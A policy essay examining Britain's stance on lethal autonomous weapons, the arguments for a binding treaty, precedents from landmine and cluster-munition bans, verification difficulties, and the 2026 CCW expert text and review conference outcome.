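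The commander's responsibility is also the best answer to the fear of impunity. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*). Russia is responsible for what its forces launch, whatever the software did. An officer who knowingly releases a weapon that can't spare civilians may also be guilty of a war crime, whether or not the weapon uses AI.

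The gap in existing law is narrower than the 2018 briefing suggested. It arises when an officer reasonably trusts a weapon that then does something nobody predicted. Probably neither the officer nor the programmers have committed a crime. The same is true of an aircrew whose bomb goes astray because of a hidden fault, but complex software may make such surprises much more common.

Naming one person as responsible doesn't solve this. Enemark warns against blaming a "predesignated scapegoat" who could neither understand the system nor intervene. The Ministry of Defence has appointed "Accountable Officers" for its AI work, but it would be fair to hold them accountable for a mistake only if they had enough knowledge and authority to prevent it. The treaty's duties to understand and limit a weapon would help with that, although Britain could adopt such duties without a treaty.

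### A gap in interpretation

According to the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Alexi Drew of the Red Cross told the Westminster roundtable in February 2025 that there was no gap in the law itself, but that a significant gap in its interpretation had led to permissive uses of autonomous weapons. The UK government had also told the UN in 2024 that "there is no gap", so the two sides agree about the law itself.

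Two governments could, for example, interpret the proportionality rule differently while both claiming to obey it. One might hold that a commander satisfies the rule by approving a search area for a week, and the other that the commander's judgement goes out of date within an hour.

Drew's view therefore supports the argument from clarity, which Donaldson, Carver and Allde put last among their reasons. It fits the second tier of the treaty, with its limits on time, area and targets. It does not support the claim that autonomous weapons cannot comply with the law, or justify a ban on accurate weapons that target people. Richard Moyes conceded to peers that such a ban goes beyond interpreting existing law. States could also settle some questions of interpretation in a non-binding code, though a government can abandon a code more easily than a treaty.

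### British policy since 2023

In December 2023, the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems called for swift agreement on "an effective international instrument" and a prohibition on systems that do not comply with humanitarian law, according to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023). But it accepted that the result could be either a binding treaty or non-binding measures. Campaigners can cite the report to support swift action, but not as an endorsement of Donaldson's treaty.

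The committee was surprised to find that Britain now had no operational definition of autonomous weapons. The Ministry of Defence had argued that a narrow definition could soon become outdated. The committee thought a future-proof definition was possible, and recommended separate ones for "fully" and "partially" autonomous systems.

The government replied in March 2024 that it was already proceeding with caution. In April, the Earl of Minto, a defence minister, told peers that defining the systems would not strengthen their lawful use, Computer Weekly reported in *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons*. He said that states that disregard the law could exploit a definition to constrain responsible ones, and that a swiftly agreed instrument would be "a gift to our adversaries". Ministers now considered a definition dangerous in itself, whereas in 2019 the lack of one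 had been the reason to wait.

Lord Browne compared this to making a suit for a man whose measurements are secret, according to Hansard (2024). Lord Lisvane, who chaired the committee, gave the government "two cheers" for accepting that accountability can't pass to machines and for promising meaningful human control throughout a system's life.

Other members were more sympathetic to the ministry. Lord Houghton, who declared advisory roles with three companies interested in military AI, said the armed forces of "more civilised societies" already regulated lethal force remarkably well. Lord Hamilton had signed the report but was certain that states would not agree to tighten the law.

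Labour came to power in July 2024 and kept much the same position. Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2024) records that when a peer asked in October whether ministers supported a treaty, Lord Coaker described Britain's part in the UN talks. In opposition he had demanded an unequivocal commitment to human oversight of AI. The Commons exchange of 30 June 2025 consisted of only a question and one follow-up. In Hansard, the armed forces minister, Luke Pollard, calls compliance with humanitarian law "absolutely essential" and does not suggest that the law needs to change.

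The review the government launched in February 2026 is less relevant than it sounds. The Ministry of Defence's *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026) covers safety and operational regulations, from development to deployment. The ministry wants these to be "as permissive and simple as possible", and asks companies which rules cost them time and money. The call for evidence doesn't mention humanitarian law, so the review is neither a legal review of particular weapons nor an inquiry into whether the laws of war are adequate.

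A few months later Al Carns, by then the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required". He said adversaries would not care about having one. Carns insisted that this was consistent with existing policy, and he may well be right, because the term "context-appropriate" is flexible enough to allow it. International lawyers told the newspaper that no specific British commitment explicitly forbids removing people from targeting decisions. One of them, Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, warned that doing so could put "significant pressure" on existing rules on responsibility, foreseeability and civilian protection.

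Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, has continued Britain's investment in military AI. In August he signed an agreement that lets Britain train its systems on Ukrainian battlefield data, and Cole and Wilkinson report that the Defence Investment Plan allocates over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. Britain's position on new law has not changed. In November it was among the states that resisted a binding treaty and preferred a non-binding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

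## Would a treaty work if the main military powers stay out?

The campaign also argued that a treaty would make Britain safer, a point meant for ministers who thought existing law was good enough. This argument appears mainly in two papers that don't carry Donaldson's name: the September 2020 submission and a follow-up briefing, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *The Integrated Review and the risk of AI weapons* (2021).

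In the submission, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warned that software and dual-use hardware spread so easily that "no state alone can address this risk". Terrorists could obtain autonomous weapons, and authoritarian governments could use them at borders or against protesters. Ministers had said Britain did not intend to develop such weapons, but the campaign replied that this would not protect the country from weapons built by others. The 2021 briefing warned of an "unwinnable arms race" as the Ministry of Defence prepared to invest at least £6.6 billion in research and development over four years.

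This reasoning supports a treaty but also raises a problem for it. If British restraint protects nobody while Russia arms itself, joint restraint by Britain, Austria and Brazil might also do little to protect anyone.

### How cheap are the weapons?

In the 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that small autonomous weapons could cost 5 to 10 dollars each, so the price of one F-35 fighter would buy 20 million of them. UNA-UK publicised the figure that December in *Crucial UN meeting on killer robots as Reith Lectures highlight growing concern*.

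The calculation works only at the bottom of that price range. Twenty million weapons at $5 each cost $100 million, a little more than a basic F-35. At $10 each, the same money buys only 10 million weapons.

Real attack drones cost far more. Press reports from Ukraine in 2024 and 2025 usually put the price of a basic first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers into its target through a video link, at about $400 to $500. At that price, $100 million would buy 200,000 to 250,000 drones, roughly a hundredth of Russell's number. Most of those drones still need a pilot, and a processor that finds targets by itself adds to the price. Long-range drones of the Shahed type cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

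Russell was describing what mass production might make possible, so Ukrainian prices don't refute him. But UNA-UK was wrong to repeat his figure without saying that nobody sold such a weapon. Even a price of $500 per drone is worrying, since a small armed group could afford hundreds. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told Imogen Foulkes of NPR in November 2026 that individuals and criminal groups could already buy or build some autonomous weapons.

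It is less clear how a treaty would stop terrorists, since they don't sign treaties and nobody can recall software once people have copied it. A treaty could still reduce the number of factories making finished weapons, and oblige governments to control exports so that fewer weapons reach terrorists. Diplomats have made little progress on this. The day before the United Nations expert group adopted its text, Armenia said it regretted that the revised draft did not deal with transfers or with the risk of weapons ending up in the wrong hands, according to an automatic transcript (*Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

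A CCW protocol would not cover repression such as a police force turning an autonomous gun on protesters, because the CCW's rules apply to armed conflict and exclude riots and other internal disturbances. The campaign's 2019 outline covered policing, but states would have to agree on that part outside the CCW.

### Lasers, landmines and cluster bombs

The 2020 submission claimed that treaties had made biological and chemical weapons, landmines, blinding lasers and cluster munitions less common, and in some cases non-existent. Donaldson and his co-authors had made a similar argument in 2018.

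The laser ban is the most encouraging precedent because the main military powers joined it, but they gave up little by doing so. The 1995 protocol prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and leaves armies free to use lasers for measuring distance or guiding bombs. Many generals now think that autonomy might win them a war, which few believed about blinding enemy soldiers.

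Landmines and cluster munitions are closer to the present case, because armies valued both and the United States, Russia and China rejected both bans. Supporters bypassed those three countries by negotiating outside the CCW. Canada led the talks that produced the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, and Norway led those that produced the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Britain joined both treaties.

These treaties changed behaviour even among states that stayed out. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, although the United States had not joined the convention. Campaigners expect stigma to work in this way, with customers disappearing, investors becoming nervous, and allies that have joined not wanting the weapons used in joint operations. India seems to take the possibility seriously. In September 2026 it told other CCW members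 they should avoid "stigmatization of emerging technologies", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript.

Stigma is much weaker in a major war. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, and both armies have fired cluster munitions. In 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded that Britain discouraged their use, but the shipments went ahead.

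Since then, some states that joined have left. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia left the Mine Ban Treaty that December, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said in March 2025 that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed more freedom to choose weapons. Finland also cited the long-term danger from Russia, with which it shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres.

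These withdrawals are the best evidence for the objection that a treaty would bind only law-abiding states. All five governments had accepted a humanitarian rule, and they abandoned it when a neighbour that had never accepted it became more threatening. But more than 150 states remain in the Mine Ban Treaty, including Britain. The withdrawals suggest that states are most likely to stay in such a treaty when they don't expect to fight a non-member soon.

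### Useful in battle and hard to check

In his book *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, the analyst who praised the Red Cross proposal, compared many past attempts to ban weapons. He concluded that success depends largely on how horrible a weapon seems, how useful it seems, and how many countries have to cooperate. Autonomous weapons seem horrible, which favors a ban, but they also seem useful, and a ban would need many countries to cooperate.

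The war in Ukraine has made the usefulness of autonomous weapons much clearer. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last few hundred metres, but a drone that can finish the attack alone will still hit. If the pilot has already picked out a particular truck and the software only follows it, the drone is probably no more autonomous, in the ICRC's sense, than Storm Shadow. But once the drone can follow a truck, engineers have a strong incentive to let it search for one after the link is cut.

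The two-tier treaty would allow that second step against military vehicles, within limits on area and time, but it would not allow the drone to hunt soldiers on foot. This would be a real sacrifice for a country facing infantry assaults, and the hardest part of the treaty to defend if the attacker had no such rule.

The difficulty of verification makes the problem worse. Inspectors can count missiles or watch a government destroy its mines, but they can't easily tell whether a drone will ask for permission before it fires, because an operator might change that with a software update an hour before the attack. Even if inspectors saw the code, they would not know which version the army would load in wartime. The treaty's limits on duration and area are even harder to check from outside because they depend on what a commander decides on the day.

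The 1972 convention on biological weapons has no inspections, and the 2020 submission cited it among the successes. But the Soviet Union joined that convention and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years afterwards. If one side in an arms race suspects the other of cheating and can't check, it will be tempted to cheat as well.

Some evidence would still be available. Manufacturers advertise what their weapons can do, as Samsung did with its sentry gun, and investigators can examine wreckage. A treaty could also require armies to record who activated a weapon and with what limits. Such evidence might expose a persistent violator after the fact, but it would not give a neighbour much warning.

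The arguments about Russia also apply unequally to the two tiers. An army benefits from understanding its own weapons and keeping them within limits whatever its enemy does, because a drone that attacks unpredictably may hit its own side. Britain could therefore accept most of the second tier without waiting for Russia. Accepting the first tier would be riskier, since a ban on targeting people may deprive an army of effective weapons.

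### How consensus stopped a mandate in 2021

Donaldson signed his last letter to Ben Wallace ten days before a CCW review conference, which states hold every five years. According to UNA-UK, most states in the expert group that met beforehand wanted to negotiate a binding instrument, but a few states, including Britain, the United States, India and Russia, used the consensus rule to block progress. The experts recommended no mandate and left the decision to the conference. The conference agreed only to more expert meetings. These took up ten days in 2022, according to the *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (UN Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, 2022).

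Britain helped the great powers prevent a negotiation that most of the states present wanted, rather than merely waiting for them. This matters for Donaldson's argument because a change in British policy would have removed one objection, though three other governments could still have blocked the mandate.

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block it. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed resolutions on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5 in 2023 and 161 to 3 in 2024. Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed the 2025 vote of 156 to 5, although the United States, which had voted yes in 2023, voted no. The next year, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

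The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General for a report, and the 2024 one arranged consultations in New York. In 2025 the UN General Assembly called on CCW members to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiations". None of these votes was for a treaty, and Britain voted yes in 2023 while opposing a binding instrument. Attendance also affects the totals. The 2023 resolution received 152 votes in the full Assembly, 12 fewer than in the committee a few weeks earlier.

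### Why the counts of supporters differ

Campaigners quote much lower numbers when they count support for a treaty. The UK campaign's April 2021 briefing counted 30 states that had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The letter Donaldson signed that December cited 69 that supported a new binding instrument, which could regulate as well as prohibit. The number more than doubled in eight months partly because the later count covered a broader proposal. The campaign's figures for that proposal also varied, and about ten days later UNA-UK put the total at 67.

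Later totals of over 120 and over 130 also include governments that have supported a treaty through joint or regional declarations. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states made such a declaration at a conference in Costa Rica in February 2023. Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 gave the total of over 130 at the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' Westminster roundtable in 2025. Some of the states in that total must be outside the CCW, which has only 128 members.

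A stricter test is whether a government will start negotiating on a particular text. In September 2025 only 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the expert group's draft. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March 2026, after a group of African states joined the call. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that 66 of these states belonged to the CCW. That is just over half the membership, which would be enough to win a vote but is far from consensus.

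In November 2026, halfway through the next review conference, the campaign published a new count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A count taken around one CCW meeting can easily miss states that don't belong to the convention or didn't speak, so the lower figure doesn't show that support has fallen from 130.

### What states agreed in 2026

The expert group adopted its text by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called this "a monumental result". The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law, and lists measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. France said the text preserved the two-tier design.

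The chair achieved this partly by cutting text. In the final week he removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, covered manufacturing among other issues. The United Nations transcript records that some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Austria later complained that a few delegations had demanded "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. France listed further omissions, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change the parameters of its own mission.

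The draft also left out the ICRC's August proposal to ban systems that target people. A treaty with the same text would not have met the first demand in Donaldson's 2021 letter.

The review conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting, they proposed to do so within one year. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines. After an all-night session, delegates agreed early on 21 November "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument by 2028, and left open whether it would be legally binding.

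The four powers did not all want the same thing:

- Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could even reduce harm. During the conference its foreign ministry called restrictions "premature", according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026).
- The United States wanted more time for technical and legal work, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about what armies do in practice.
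- China supported developing rules within the CCW, on a mandate everyone could accept. It has said since 2018 that it favours banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development, and it defines them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify.
- Britain praised the September text and wanted a new mandate to build on it, but it preferred a non-binding agreement.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Both are partly right. Under the 2023 mandate, experts had to produce only "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). Now they are supposed to produce the instrument itself. But Russia can still block the instrument in 2028, just as it could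 block a negotiating mandate in 2026.

### Should supporters leave Geneva?

UNA-UK wrote in 2021 that if the conference failed, supporters would need to consider another route, as they had with landmines and cluster munitions, and five years later they face the same choice. At the Westminster roundtable, Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who helped create the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, argued that waiting for full consensus could be harmful. Panellists suggested talks outside the UN, or a treaty led by one sponsoring government.

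No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban, which shows the risk. The Arms Trade Treaty is a more hopeful model. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on its text, and within a week supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Britain championed the treaty and joined it. China abstained but joined in 2020, while Russia has stayed out.

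Another possible route, which Panama raised in September, is inside the CCW. Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol, but that conference would probably still work by consensus, as is the CCW's custom.

Moving the talks out of the CCW would draw objections even from some states that want new law. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate in September but warned against moving the talks, because separate forums might deepen divisions. Britain called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject, and India opposed any parallel set of rules. Hesitant governments also have a respectable reason to stay in the CCW, since a new mandate runs until 2028.

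The main argument for staying in the CCW is that an agreement there would include the powers most likely to use the weapons. But Russia rejects new restrictions in any forum, so supporters would probably lose little Russian cooperation by leaving. The greater risk is losing countries such as Britain, France and South Korea, which have advanced arms industries and might accept some limits. A treaty with those countries but without Russia could still influence what manufacturers build and what allies will do together. If they stayed out too, the treaty would mostly bind states that have no such weapons.
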